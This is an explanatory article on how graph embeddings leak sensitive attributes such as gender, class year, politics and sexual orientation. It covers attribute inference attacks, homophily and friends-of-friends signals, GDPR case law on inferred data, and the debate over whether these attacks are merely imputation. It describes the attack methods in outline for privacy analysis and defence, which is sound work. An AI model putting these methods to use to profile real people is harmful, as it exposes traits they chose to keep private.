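# How graph embeddings leak sensitive attributes, and the disentangling defences against it

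## Node embeddings, private attributes and the inference attack

A graph embedding is a set of short numerical vectors, one for each node of a network. The nodes might be people linked by friendships or papers linked by references. Each vector is called a node embedding and has 16 numbers in some models and 128 in others. Most machine-learning programs need vectors as input, so a company computes the vectors once, and other programs use them to suggest friends or sort users by interest.

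Someone who holds these vectors and knows the political leaning of a few hundred users can often work out the leaning of the rest, even if the embedding model never received that information. A private property like this is called the sensitive attribute, usually written S. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to train embeddings that stay useful while hiding S. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) presented their method, in *Adversarial Privacy Preserving Graph Embedding against Inference Attack*, as the first graph embedding algorithm with that aim.

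### From a graph to vectors

Two matrices describe a graph with N nodes. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i, column j if nodes i and j share a link, and a 0 otherwise. Each row of the feature matrix X lists what the graph's owner knows about one node, such as a user's age and hometown or the words in a paper. An embedding method turns A and X into a matrix Z, whose row z_i is the vector for node i.

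The simpler methods use only the links. *DeepWalk* (2014) takes short random walks across the graph and treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. It then runs SkipGram, an algorithm from language modelling that gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, so nodes that often appear in the same walks get similar vectors. *node2vec* (2016) biases the walks with two settings that control how readily a walk doubles back and how far it ranges.

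Graph neural networks use the features as well. Their basic step, message passing, replaces each node's vector with a combination of its own vector and those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the step this form, known as graph convolution:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \phi\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

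H^(l) holds all the node vectors at layer l, starting from the features, H^(0) = X. The matrix Ã is A plus a link from every node to itself, so that a node's own vector enters the sum. D̃ holds the number of links each node has in Ã. Training adjusts the weights W^(l). φ is a nonlinear function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero.

For node i, the formula adds up its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, each with weight 1/√(d_i d_j), where d is a node's number of links, including its self-link. A person with three friends has d = 4, so her own vector gets weight 1/4. Friends with more links get less weight. A friend linked only to her has d = 2 and gets 1/√8, about 0.35, while a friend with 99 friendships has d = 100 and gets 0.05. Models usually stack two such layers, which brings in friends of friends.

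Training a model to classify nodes minimises the cross-entropy over the labelled nodes, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gives to their correct classes. Training needs few labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per subject on Cora, a standard citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subjects.

### Graph autoencoders

Often there are no labels at all, and the links themselves have to serve as the training target. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, built a model for this case. Its encoder is a two-layer graph convolutional network that outputs Z. Its decoder takes the inner product of two node vectors and squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1 that the two nodes share a link:

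$$\hat A_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$$

Training compares these probabilities with the real links through the loss

$$L_{\text{link}} = -\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}\log \hat A_{ij} + (1-A_{ij})\log(1-\hat A_{ij})\right]$$

The first term penalises a low probability on a real link, and the second penalises a high probability on a missing one. Li and colleagues print only the first term. The second is needed because a model could drive the first to zero by predicting a link between every pair of nodes. Kipf and Welling also give real links extra weight, since most pairs of nodes in a real network have no link. The survey *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead writes the loss as the squared difference between A and Â.

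The variational graph autoencoder learns a probability distribution for each node instead of a fixed vector. Its encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for every coordinate, and the model draws z_i by adding random noise of size σ_i to μ_i. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(Z|X,A)}\left[\log p(A|Z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(Z|X,A)\,\|\,p(Z)\right]$$

The first part measures how well the vectors rebuild the links, averaged over the random draws. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed prior p(Z) and is zero when the two are the same. The prior is a standard normal distribution for every node. Each coordinate adds a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder sets μ = 0 and σ = 1 for a node, the penalty is zero, but the node's vector is pure noise and contains no information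 about it. Any information about the node therefore incurs a penalty, and the variational defences exploit this.

The prior is an awkward fit, as Kipf and Welling acknowledge, because the inner-product decoder tends to push vectors away from zero while the KL term pulls them back. This mismatch did little harm in their tests, and on Cora the variational and plain models performed almost equally well.

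### What the vectors are for, and how researchers score them

The utility of an embedding is how well it serves its intended tasks, usually node classification and link prediction. Node classification means predicting a harmless property of a node from its vector, such as the subject of a paper. Link prediction means predicting which pairs of nodes are linked. Kipf and Welling's link prediction test has become a common template. It removes 5 per cent of the links for tuning and 10 per cent for testing, adds an equal number of unconnected pairs to each set, and trains the model on the remaining links. The model is then scored on how well it distinguishes the removed links from the unconnected pairs.

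| Score | What it measures | What a guesser with no information gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of nodes classified correctly | The share of the commonest class |
| Macro-F1 | F1 for each class, averaged with equal weight | Depends on the classes; 0.41 for a constant guess on a 70/30 split |
| AUC | Probability that a random true case ranks above a random false one | 0.5, whatever the split |
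| Average precision | Precision averaged down the model's ranking | The share of true cases; 0.5 in the link test above |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's predictions for a class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's members that it finds). The 0.41 in the table comes from predicting that everyone is a man in a group that is 70 per cent men. Precision for men is 0.7 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 for men of 0.82. The F1 for women is zero, so the average is 0.41.

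In Kipf and Welling's comparison on Cora, DeepWalk reached an AUC of 83.1 per cent. The graph autoencoder reached 84.3 per cent without node features and 91.0 per cent with them, so on this network the features mattered far more than the choice of method.

### The attack

An attribute inference attack runs in four steps. The formal version comes from Li and colleagues.

1. The owner of a network releases the embeddings Z. Their example is a social network that publishes its users' vectors for academic research.
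2. The attacker obtains S for some of the users, by buying the data, crawling web pages or hacking. There may be no need for anything underhand. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, point out that a small fraction of users put details such as gender or location on their public profiles, while others keep them private.
3. The attacker trains a classifier on those users, with the vector as input and S as the answer.
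4. The attacker applies the classifier to everybody else's vectors and takes the most probable value of S for each person.

The attacker doesn't need the graph, the features or the embedding model. Li and colleagues put no limit on the type of classifier, and Duddu and colleagues tried neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. The attacker does need to match some rows of Z to people, so that the known labels can be paired with the right vectors. The labels should also belong to people in the same release, because a classifier fitted to one embedding may be useless on another. Applying the same rotation to every vector leaves all the inner products unchanged, so two separately trained autoencoders can rebuild the same links from quite different coordinates.

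Several defences train a simulated attacker alongside the embedding and adjust the embedding to make that attacker fail. Even if it does fail, a new classifier trained on the finished vectors, as in step 3, may still infer the private attribute.

Two other attacks on embeddings are membership inference, which aims to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data, and link reconstruction, which aims to recover friendships from the vectors. Duddu and colleagues ran both on citation networks, where random guessing would be right half the time. Their best membership attack on a model's output scores was right 78 per cent of the time on Cora, and their link attack 91 per cent. An embedding could resist both attacks and still reveal everyone's politics. For the same reason, Li and colleagues argue that differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the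 output, does not prevent attribute inference.

### How much an attacker has learned

If 70 per cent of users are men, guessing "man" every time is right 70 per cent of the time without using the embeddings. This is the majority baseline. An attacker with 72 per cent accuracy beats it by two points, and an attacker with 68 per cent has not shown any leakage. Duddu and colleagues measure adversary advantage as 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which suits their membership and link tests because the two answers are equally common there. On the 70/30 attribute, always guessing "man" would score an advantage of 0.4.

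Accuracy can also miss a leak. Suppose 20 per cent of users hold a certain belief, and the vectors split users into two equal groups, one with 30 per cent believers and the other with 10 per cent. The best guess for every user is still "non-believer", so accuracy stays at the baseline of 80 per cent. Yet anyone with the vectors can tell that users in the first group are three times as likely to be believers as those in the second. AUC reflects this difference, at 0.66 against a chance level of 0.5.

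Mutual information captures leaks of every kind. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about S before anyone sees a vector, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which comes out in bits. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Mutual information is the difference, I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z). For a population that is half men and half women, with vectors that point to the right gender 90 per cent of the time for both:

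H(S) = 1 bit, and H(S|Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

I(S;Z) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

In the minority-belief example, the mutual information is about 0.05 bits. If it is exactly zero, S and Z are independent and no classifier can do better on average than the majority baseline. With 16 or more continuous numbers per node and a few thousand nodes, nobody can compute I(S;Z) exactly, so a defence that aims to reduce it has to use an estimate or a bound.

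### Who holds the vectors, and what the law protects

Li and colleagues name social networks and providers of internet-connected devices as likely publishers, passing data to outside analysts for research and business. The people in the graph have little say in what happens to the data afterwards. Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that consent becomes a farce when a company can derive facts a person never agreed to share, and cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred traits such as gender, age, religion and health.

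The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain kinds of data unless an exemption applies. *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) states that Article 9 covers data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person. The list is exhaustive and does not include gender, age or marital status, so an embedding that leaks only a user's gender falls under the GDPR's ordinary rules, not the ban.

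The ban can also cover data that only indirectly reveal a listed trait. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this in case C-184/20 on 1 August 2022. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online with the name of the spouse or partner. The name itself is not sensitive, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing special-category data, because a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the protection.

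Customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even without a prescription, and even if the medicine is only probably for the person who ordered it, according to the CJEU's *GDPR* (2024) press release on the Lindenapotheke case. Rijo notes that a German administrative court applied similar logic to shopping-cart contents in November 2025. But in July 2026 the CJEU found that doping data are not necessarily health data. That case, C-474/24, concerned the online publication of athletes' doping bans, as MLex reported in *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026).

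None of these cases concerned a learned vector, though the reasoning seems to apply to one. If a vector belongs to an identifiable person and a classifier can infer that person's politics from it with fair probability, anyone with the classifier can make the deduction the court described. It remains unclear how probable the inference must be, and an attack two points above the majority baseline would be a hard case. Solove thinks privacy law faces a problem whichever way it treats inferences, because ordinary data now yield sensitive facts so easily that the two are nearly impossible to separate.

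EU lawmakers have so far left the court's interpretation in place. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that the European Commission had removed a change to the treatment of sensitive data from its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that the member states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, and that talks between the EU institutions are still to come.

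## Why embeddings reveal attributes that were left out

Deleting a sensitive attribute's column from the feature matrix before training rarely protects it much, because the rest of the data still contains most of the same information. People's friends, dormitories and tastes, which an embedding model compresses into its vectors, correlate with their age, gender and politics. Researchers were inferring such attributes from plain friend lists a decade before anyone attacked an embedding.

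### Guessing from friend lists

In 2009 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the university's network. They found that the share of a man's friends who said they were gay was a good predictor of whether he was gay, and they used it to build a logistic regression (a model that turns such numbers into a probability). According to FlowingData, gay men had around seven times as many gay friends as straight men. The students tested the program on men they privately knew to be gay, and Times Higher Education's *‘Too much information’* reported that it classified all of them as gay. That test can't show how many straight men the program also classified as gay.

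Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) used a far larger dataset in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, with 3.4 million profiles and 11 million friendships. The Internet Archive had saved the data from the public pages of Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. They grouped users by gender and by the gender they wanted to date, then counted how many people of each type were one, two and three links away from each user. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on users who had disclosed their orientation, and used it to predict the orientation of the rest.

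Predictions improved as more people disclosed, but very unevenly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose twelve times as fast for gay men as for straight men. So a gay man who did not disclose his orientation lost privacy because of what other people chose to publish. For lesbians, the classifier's positive predictions were right up to 60 per cent of the time, but it identified only 2 to 4 per cent of the group.

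The same team also tried to profile people without accounts, using the contact lists of users. Friendster numbered its users in order of joining, so the researchers could treat those who joined later as outsiders. For outsiders with at least one friend on the site, the classifier was right 52 per cent of the time. That is a modest result, since straight men alone made up 47 per cent of the users in the first experiment. Accuracy rose with the number of friends an outsider had on the site and with how well connected those friends were.

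Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, repeated the historical audit and added relationship status. Network size and the habit of sharing contact lists multiplied each other's effect on the predictions. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, put the accuracy of the MIT study and the two Friendster studies at an AUC of around 0.80.

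### Deleting the attribute at Yale and Rochester

Li and colleagues ran the corresponding test on embeddings. They used 2005 Facebook friendships at Yale and Rochester, along with each person's gender, major, second major, class year, dormitory, high school and status as student or faculty. They trained one graph autoencoder on all the features (GAE) and another after deleting the sensitive column (GAE_RM). Both produced vectors of 64 numbers. The attacker was a small neural network, and its scores were averaged over ten runs.

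| | Yale | Rochester |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,578 | 4,563 |
| Friendships | 405,450 | 167,653 |
| Mean number of friends | 95 | 73 |
| Sensitive attribute | Class year (6 values) | Gender (2 values) |
| Attack accuracy, attribute in the input (GAE) | 0.931 | 0.781 |
| Attack accuracy, attribute deleted (GAE_RM) | 0.907 | 0.732 |
| Attack macro-F1, attribute deleted | 0.906 | 0.731 |
| Link prediction accuracy, before and after deletion | 0.856, 0.854 | 0.862, 0.857 |

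Deleting the attribute barely reduced utility or improved privacy. After deletion, a support vector machine did about as well as the neural network, scoring 0.918 for Yale and 0.724 for Rochester. An attacker who knew the class year of only 10 per cent of Yale's users could still infer it for the rest with a macro-F1 above 0.8.

Li and colleagues give no majority baseline, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Always guessing the same class gives a macro-F1 below 0.17 with six classes and below 0.5 with two, and the attacks scored far higher. For Rochester, the accuracy baseline can also be estimated. The attack on the GAE vectors had the same accuracy and macro-F1, 0.781, so it must have classified about as many men as women correctly, roughly 39 per cent of the test set each. Even if all its mistakes fell on one gender, that gender would make up little more than 60 per cent of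 the people, so an attack accuracy of 0.732 is at least about ten points above the baseline.

Class year stands in here for attributes that people want to hide, though it is hardly secret itself. It is easy to predict because students make friends in their own year.

### Features that stand in for the missing one

After class year was deleted from the Yale data, the feature matrix still held each person's dormitory, major, high school and status. If first-year students mostly live together, the dormitory column reveals much of the class-year column. So does status, which Li and colleagues describe as strongly related to class year. They trained their baseline models to predict a utility attribute as well as the links, and at Yale that attribute was status, so training encouraged the models to keep a proxy for class year.

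Data can reveal a private attribute without having any obvious connection to it. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski and colleagues (2013) used the Facebook Likes of over 58,000 volunteers. Their model correctly distinguished gay from straight men in 88 per cent of cases and Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent. Hinds and Joinson note that the Likes that pointed to gay men included a make-up brand and the musical *Wicked*. The method resembles the attack on an embedding because it first compressed the Likes into a smaller set of numbers and then fitted a regression to them. The compression did not remove the private traits because they were part of the pattern that the numbers preserved.

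An owner could then delete the proxies, but there may be hundreds, each only slightly informative, and deleting them would make the embedding less useful.

### Homophily

Homophily is the tendency of linked people to share an attribute more often than chance would predict. In a sample of the Friendster network, about 30 per cent of links joined two people in the same class, out of eight defined by gender and romantic interest. Judging from the class sizes, random pairing would have given about 21 per cent. Each link is only a weak clue to a person's class, but many links together give a much stronger one.

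Suppose S has two equally common values and each friend shares a person's value with probability p = 0.6, independently of the other friends. The attacker knows the friends' values and goes with the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie. With one friend this is right 60 per cent of the time. With ten friends it is right about 73 per cent of the time, and with 100 friends about 98 per cent. For n friends the accuracy is roughly

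$$\Phi\left(\frac{(p-\tfrac12)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The lead of the true value over the other grows in proportion to n, while random variation grows only with √n. At Yale's average of 95 friends, the formula gives 98 per cent. At Rochester's 73, an accuracy of 73 per cent would need p to be only about 0.54, a bias that nobody would notice by looking at individual friend lists.

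Assuming that friends are independent overstates the attacker's accuracy, because real friendships cluster. If a woman plays in a women's rugby team, fifteen of her friends may be women for that one reason. When friends' values have a correlation of ρ with one another, beyond what the person's own value explains, n friends give only about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 friends are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the accuracy falls from 98 per cent to about 73. Adding more friends barely helps after that, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten.

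An attacker also won't know every friend's value. If one user in ten has disclosed theirs, a Yale student with 95 friends has nine or ten whose values the attacker can use. And p is an average that may describe few people. Someone whose friends are nearly all of the same gender is easy to classify, but for someone with an even mixture, the attacker can do little better than guess.

### Message passing

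After k rounds of message passing, a node has incorporated information from every node within k links (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). If neighbours share S and the remaining features contain a faint trace of it, averaging over neighbours can make that trace clearer or obscure it. A simple model shows which happens.

Let S be +1 or −1, and give each person one remaining feature, equal to a × S plus random noise of size σ. With a = 0.3σ, a guess from this feature alone is right about 62 per cent of the time. Now replace each person's feature with the plain average over that person and d friends, each of whom shares S with probability p. The part due to S shrinks, because some friends have the other value, but the noise also shrinks, because independent errors cancel. For a weak feature, the ratio of signal to noise changes by the factor

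$$\frac{1+d(2p-1)}{\sqrt{d+1}}$$

Averaging makes the attribute easier to read when this factor is above 1 and harder to read when it lies between −1 and 1. For the leak to grow, p has to exceed about 0.62 with ten friends and about 0.55 with 95 friends.

| Chance that a friend shares S | Friends | Accuracy from own feature | Accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 62% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 62% | 60% |
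| 0.6 | 95 | 62% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 62% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 62% | 67% |

The last row shows heterophily, in which people mostly link to those unlike themselves, as on a heterosexual dating site. Averaging reverses the signal, but a classifier trained on known labels learns to correct for this. Averaging therefore protects S only where links happen to be nearly unrelated to it, and fails where people tend to link to others either like or unlike them.

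When the features already identify S exactly, averaging can only make it harder to recover. With ten friends and p = 0.6, the sign of the average matches a person's own value 83 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent without averaging. This may be why the attack on Rochester gender reached only 0.781 when gender was in the input. Each graph convolution gives the vector of a person with 73 friends a weight of 1/74, so any information about her gender is mixed with that of many other people.

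Among other things, the model does not account for graph convolution giving less weight to popular friends, training adjusting the weights, or a real embedding having many coordinates that an attacker can combine. Deeper networks also lose information of every kind through over-smoothing, in which each vector becomes an average over so much of the graph that all the vectors look alike. Duddu and colleagues saw this in their membership attack, whose accuracy against graph convolutional networks fell by 8 per cent as the networks went from two layers to six. Beyond eight layers, the networks could no longer do their own task. Adding layers to hide S would presumably have similar results, though their experiment did not cover attributes.

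### The loss that rebuilds the links

Even with no features at all, training places friends close together. The graph autoencoder's loss rewards a high inner product for linked pairs and a low one for the others. If training moved the vectors directly, each small step of size η would change the vector of person i as follows, where Â_ij is the model's current probability of a link between i and j:

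$$\text{linked: } z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,(1-\hat A_{ij})\,z_j \qquad\qquad \text{not linked: } z_i \leftarrow z_i - \eta\,\hat A_{ij}\,z_j$$

Each friend's vector pulls z_i towards it, and pulls harder when the model gives their link a low probability. Strangers' vectors push z_i away. In an actual graph autoencoder, each training step changes the encoder's weights and so moves many vectors at once, but the loss still favours placing friends close together and strangers apart. DeepWalk and node2vec produce a similar arrangement through their random walks.

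With homophily, a person's position in the vector space becomes informative about S, so the attacker no longer needs friend lists. A classifier that learns which regions contain mostly women is, in effect, predicting each target's gender by a vote among the labelled people nearby, most of whom are friends or share friends with the target.

Duddu and colleagues tested this channel on its own by attacking DeepWalk and node2vec vectors, which are computed only from links. In a Facebook network of 4,039 accounts and 88,234 links, the attack tried to predict gender, recorded as male, female or other. In a network of 7,624 users in Asia of the music site LastFM, with 27,806 mutual follows, it tried to predict which of 18 locations each user was in. The attacker knew the target attribute for 30 per cent of users. The table gives each classifier's F1 score.

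| Target and embedding | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook gender, DeepWalk | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Facebook gender, node2vec | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| LastFM location, DeepWalk | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LastFM location, node2vec | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The location result is strong evidence of a leak. Although Duddu and colleagues report no chance level, the score changed by about 20 points with the embedding method, whereas a constant guess would score the same with any embedding. Raising the known share to 50 per cent lifted the best node2vec score to 0.86.

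The gender result is much harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify how it averaged F1 over the three classes. If each class counted equally, a constant guess could not score above 0.33, and 0.61 would be a substantial leak. If F1 was calculated from all the predictions pooled together, it would equal accuracy, and 0.61 might be close to the share of the more common gender. More labels hardly improved the score, which would be consistent with pooling but doesn't establish it.

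The homophily formula helps explain why the attack worked better on LastFM, where users had about seven links each, than on Facebook, where they had about 44. LastFM users mostly follow people from their own country, so a few links are enough to infer it, whereas Facebook users have friends of mixed gender, so even many links reveal less about their own.

### Friends of friends

Homophily doesn't easily explain how embeddings reveal gender, because gender homophily can be weak or nonexistent in practice, as Altenburger and Ugander (2017) note in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*. If each friend has a 0.5 probability of sharing a person's gender, a majority vote among friends is right only half the time, however many friends there are. But Altenburger and Ugander also found that some people have mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, to a greater degree than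 chance would produce if everyone had the same probability of befriending a woman. They call this pattern monophily, and a person's preference may have nothing to do with their own gender.

Monophily makes people resemble their friends' friends, even if they don't resemble their friends, as Altenburger explained in an abstract for the Network Science Institute. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women draw 80 per cent of their friends from among women, and that everyone else draws 80 per cent from among men. Across the whole network, a friend has an even chance of sharing a person's gender, so homophily is zero. But if Anna has a friend, Ben, and four fifths of his other friends are women, then Anna is a woman with probability 0.8. Two friends of the same person share a gender with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

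Here too, an attacker can combine clues. If Anna has ten friends and the attacker can see which gender is more common in each of their friend lists, the attacker can guess her gender by majority vote and be right about 98 per cent of the time. The genders of the ten friends themselves would not help. Real preferences are surely less extreme, but a study by Altenburger and Ugander, published in a journal in 2018, found the effect in actual networks. Stanford News (2018) reported that friends' friends reveal a gender that people hide online. Scientific American's *Friends of Friends Can Reveal Hidden Information about a Person* mentions three types of network in the analysis, one of them an online social network.

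Embeddings pick up this signal without being designed to. Two layers of graph convolution reach friends of friends directly. The link loss also captures the signal, because it pulls two women who both know Ben towards the same vector even if they have never met. This may help explain Li and colleagues' results at Rochester. They describe users' links as almost irrelevant to gender, which may be true of direct friendships, but the attack still found the gender of 73 per cent of users after the deletion. Their experiment can't separate the effect of friends of friends from that of features such as major and dormitory.

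This matters for defences that edit the graph. Li and colleagues criticise the older ones for considering only direct friendships, and propose training the embedding itself to hide S. In the monophily example, cutting Anna's links to her female friends would do little to hide her gender, because Ben's friendships with other people, which she may not know about, reveal it.

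## Whether an embedding reveals more than the graph already does

An attacker who works out Anna's gender from her vector relies on patterns that existed in the friendship network before anyone trained an embedding. Some researchers still count every successful prediction of S as a leak, while others count only how much the released embedding improves on what an attacker could have guessed without it.

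### Two ways to count

In statistics, imputation means filling in a missing value from the data around it. Jayaraman and Evans challenged attack research with the title of their 2022 paper, *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* If someone without the release could guess S equally well, the attack has revealed a regularity in the population rather than anything the release leaked.

Let K stand for everything the attacker holds before the release. The broad count of a leak is the mutual information I(S;Z). The narrow count is the conditional version:

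$$I(S;Z\,|\,K) = H(S\,|\,K) - H(S\,|\,K,Z)$$

This is the uncertainty about S that the vectors remove after K has removed what it can.

The two counts differ most for an embedding trained without S. The model computes Z from the links A, the remaining features X and random starting weights, so Z contains no further information about S once A and X are known, and I(S;Z|A,X) is zero however accurate the attack is. On the Rochester data, Li and colleagues' attack still beat the majority baseline after they had deleted the gender column. Under the broad count, that whole margin is leakage. Under the narrow count, all of it is leakage if the attacker has never seen the friendships, and none of it is if the attacker has the full graph and the other features.

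The broad count reflects the harm better, since a woman whose employer infers her religion is harmed just as much if the employer could have inferred it from another dataset. But under this count almost any useful data leaks, and a defence scores worse because of correlations it can't affect. The narrow count measures only what the data owner controls, but its result depends on how much the analyst assumes the attacker already has. It also lets two companies that release equivalent vectors of the same people both avoid blame, since each can truthfully say that its own release added nothing.

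### Queries against imputation

Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023), in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, examined the imputation question for graph neural networks. They attacked a two-layer graph convolutional network trained to classify nodes. The attacker had black-box access, meaning it could submit nodes and read the returned class probabilities but could not see the model's weights or node vectors. The researchers hid the sensitive attribute of 100 randomly chosen training nodes and averaged each attack's results over ten runs.

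| Attack | Queries the model? | How it fills in a missing value |
|---|---|---|
| RI | No | Picks a random value |
| FP | No | Spreads known values of the attribute along the links |
| RI-MA | Yes | Picks random values and keeps those that make the model confident |
| FP-MA | Yes | Spreads values along the links and keeps those that make the model confident |
| SA | Yes | Trains a classifier on the outputs of a similar model that the attacker built |

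FP first gives every missing entry a random value. It then repeatedly recomputes the entries from those of linked nodes, resetting the known ones to their true values after each round. The two MA attacks also test the model's confidence, assuming that it is higher when the model receives a node's true attributes. Their confidence score is the highest class probability minus the average of the others, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.55. In each round, the attack fixes the value of the most confident node if its score passes a threshold. If no node passes, the attack lowers the threshold by 5 per cent and tries again. The rounds continue until every gap is filled.

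The attacker knew all the non-sensitive attributes. Depending on the setting, the attacker knew either none or half of the sensitive values, and either had the true links or had to build a substitute graph by linking nodes with similar features.

With no sensitive values known, querying the model made the attacks on yes-or-no attributes slightly worse, by up to 4 per cent. Olatunji and colleagues say this is because the non-sensitive data already capture most of the patterns. That explanation doesn't fit RI, which uses no data. It doesn't fit FP either, because FP estimates each attribute only from other nodes' values of the same attribute, and spreads random numbers when no values are known. A query attack that does worse than random numbers is weak, so its failure can't show that imputation alone would have recovered the attributes.

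The other setting is closer to the attack on embeddings, where the attacker knows S for some users. FP-MA did better than FP in this setting, and Olatunji and colleagues report a 21 per cent gain from querying on Cora. In their conclusion, they instead describe the same figure as the largest improvement from knowing half the sensitive values. Either way, Cora is an odd example for privacy, because its attributes record whether particular words occur in a scientific paper.

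The other results were also mixed. On PubMed, a citation network with continuous features, FP-MA had the lowest error in every setting. On LastFM it had the highest error, while RI-MA, which also queries the model, had the lowest. SA did no better than random guessing on any dataset. In hospital records from Texas, which have no natural links, random filling beat RI-MA by 10 per cent when the target records came from the same distribution as the training data and the attacker knew no sensitive values. RI-MA won when the distributions differed, with success rates of about 65 and 66 per cent. The overall conclusion, that black-box attacks generally reveal nothing beyond what imputation finds, is a fair summary of the results for yes-or-no attributes in the weaker setting, but it is too strong for the other results.

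### Class probabilities and published vectors

Even a clear result for black-box queries wouldn't settle whether published embeddings reveal more than the graph does. A query returns seven class probabilities on Cora and two on the Facebook data, whereas Li and colleagues' embeddings had 64 numbers per person. A classifier computes its probabilities from the last layer of node vectors, so the probabilities can't contain more information about S than the vectors do, and they usually contain much less. Olatunji and colleagues classify access to embeddings as white-box, meaning that the attacker sees a model's internals.

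Jayaraman and Evans also proposed a white-box attack. As Song and Palanisamy (2026) describe it in *Taipan*, the attack uses auxiliary data to find the neurons most correlated with a sensitive value, then flags a record if the weighted sum of those neurons' activations passes a threshold. A node embedding is a list of such activations, so a company that publishes one gives attackers activations they can use in this kind of attack.

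The other information an attacker has matters as much as the format of the release. Olatunji and colleagues gave their attacker every non-sensitive attribute, whereas the basic attack on an embedding needs only the vectors and some known labels.

| What the attacker holds besides the vectors | Best guess without the vectors | What the vectors add |
|---|---|---|
| S for some users | The commonest value | Everything above the majority baseline |
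| S for some users, and the links | A prediction from friends and friends of friends | Whatever the model drew from the features |
| S for some users, the links and all remaining features | Whatever a model trained on the same data could infer | Nothing, if S played no part in training |

The top row applies when, for example, a social network publishes embeddings for research but keeps its graph private. The imputation argument doesn't apply to an attacker who has only the embeddings, because the attacker has no graph to impute from.

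### An attack with no model at all

Song and Palanisamy study the opposite case, where the attacker has the graph but no embedding. The attacker knows the target graph's links, its non-sensitive attributes and the possible values of each sensitive attribute, but not anyone's actual sensitive value. They also have an auxiliary graph with sensitive labels on its nodes, perhaps from a research release, a data broker or a breach. They never query or see a model trained on the target graph.

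The Taipan attack predicts several sensitive attributes at once. It first measures which attributes go together in the auxiliary graph and groups them. It then trains a set of graph neural networks, some shared by all the attributes and some specific to a group or a single attribute. Learned weights set how much each network contributes to each prediction. To adapt to the target graph, the attack freezes these networks and adjusts only a small set of added vectors, using its own most confident predictions as provisional labels.

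The tests covered bank customers (German), credit-card customers (Credit) and users of the Slovak social network Pokec in two provinces (Pokec-n and Pokec-z). The attributes were marital status, gender and age for German, marital status and age for Credit, and region, gender and age for Pokec. In the main experiment, the researchers split each graph in half and used one half as the target graph and the other as the auxiliary graph. The table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over the attributes, with ranges across three types of graph neural network.

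| Auxiliary → target | Guessing by frequency | A separate network per attribute | Taipan |
|---|---|---|---|
| German → German | 54 | 56–69 | 67–73 |
| Credit → Credit | 50 | 63–75 | 60–66 |
| Pokec-n → Pokec-n | 48 | 77–82 | 71–77 |
| Pokec-z → Pokec-z | 50 | 78–83 | 77–80 |
| Pokec-n → Pokec-z | 51 | 67–73 | 64–66 |
| Credit → German | 46 | 44–52 | 51–54 |

Most of Taipan's design is unnecessary for a high average score. Except on the German data, an ordinary graph neural network trained separately for each attribute usually did as well or better, including when the attack moved from one Pokec province to the other. Taipan is better at predicting all of a person's attributes correctly at once. On Pokec-z it did so for up to 56 per cent of users, against 49 per cent for the best set of separate networks and 18 per cent for guessing by frequency.

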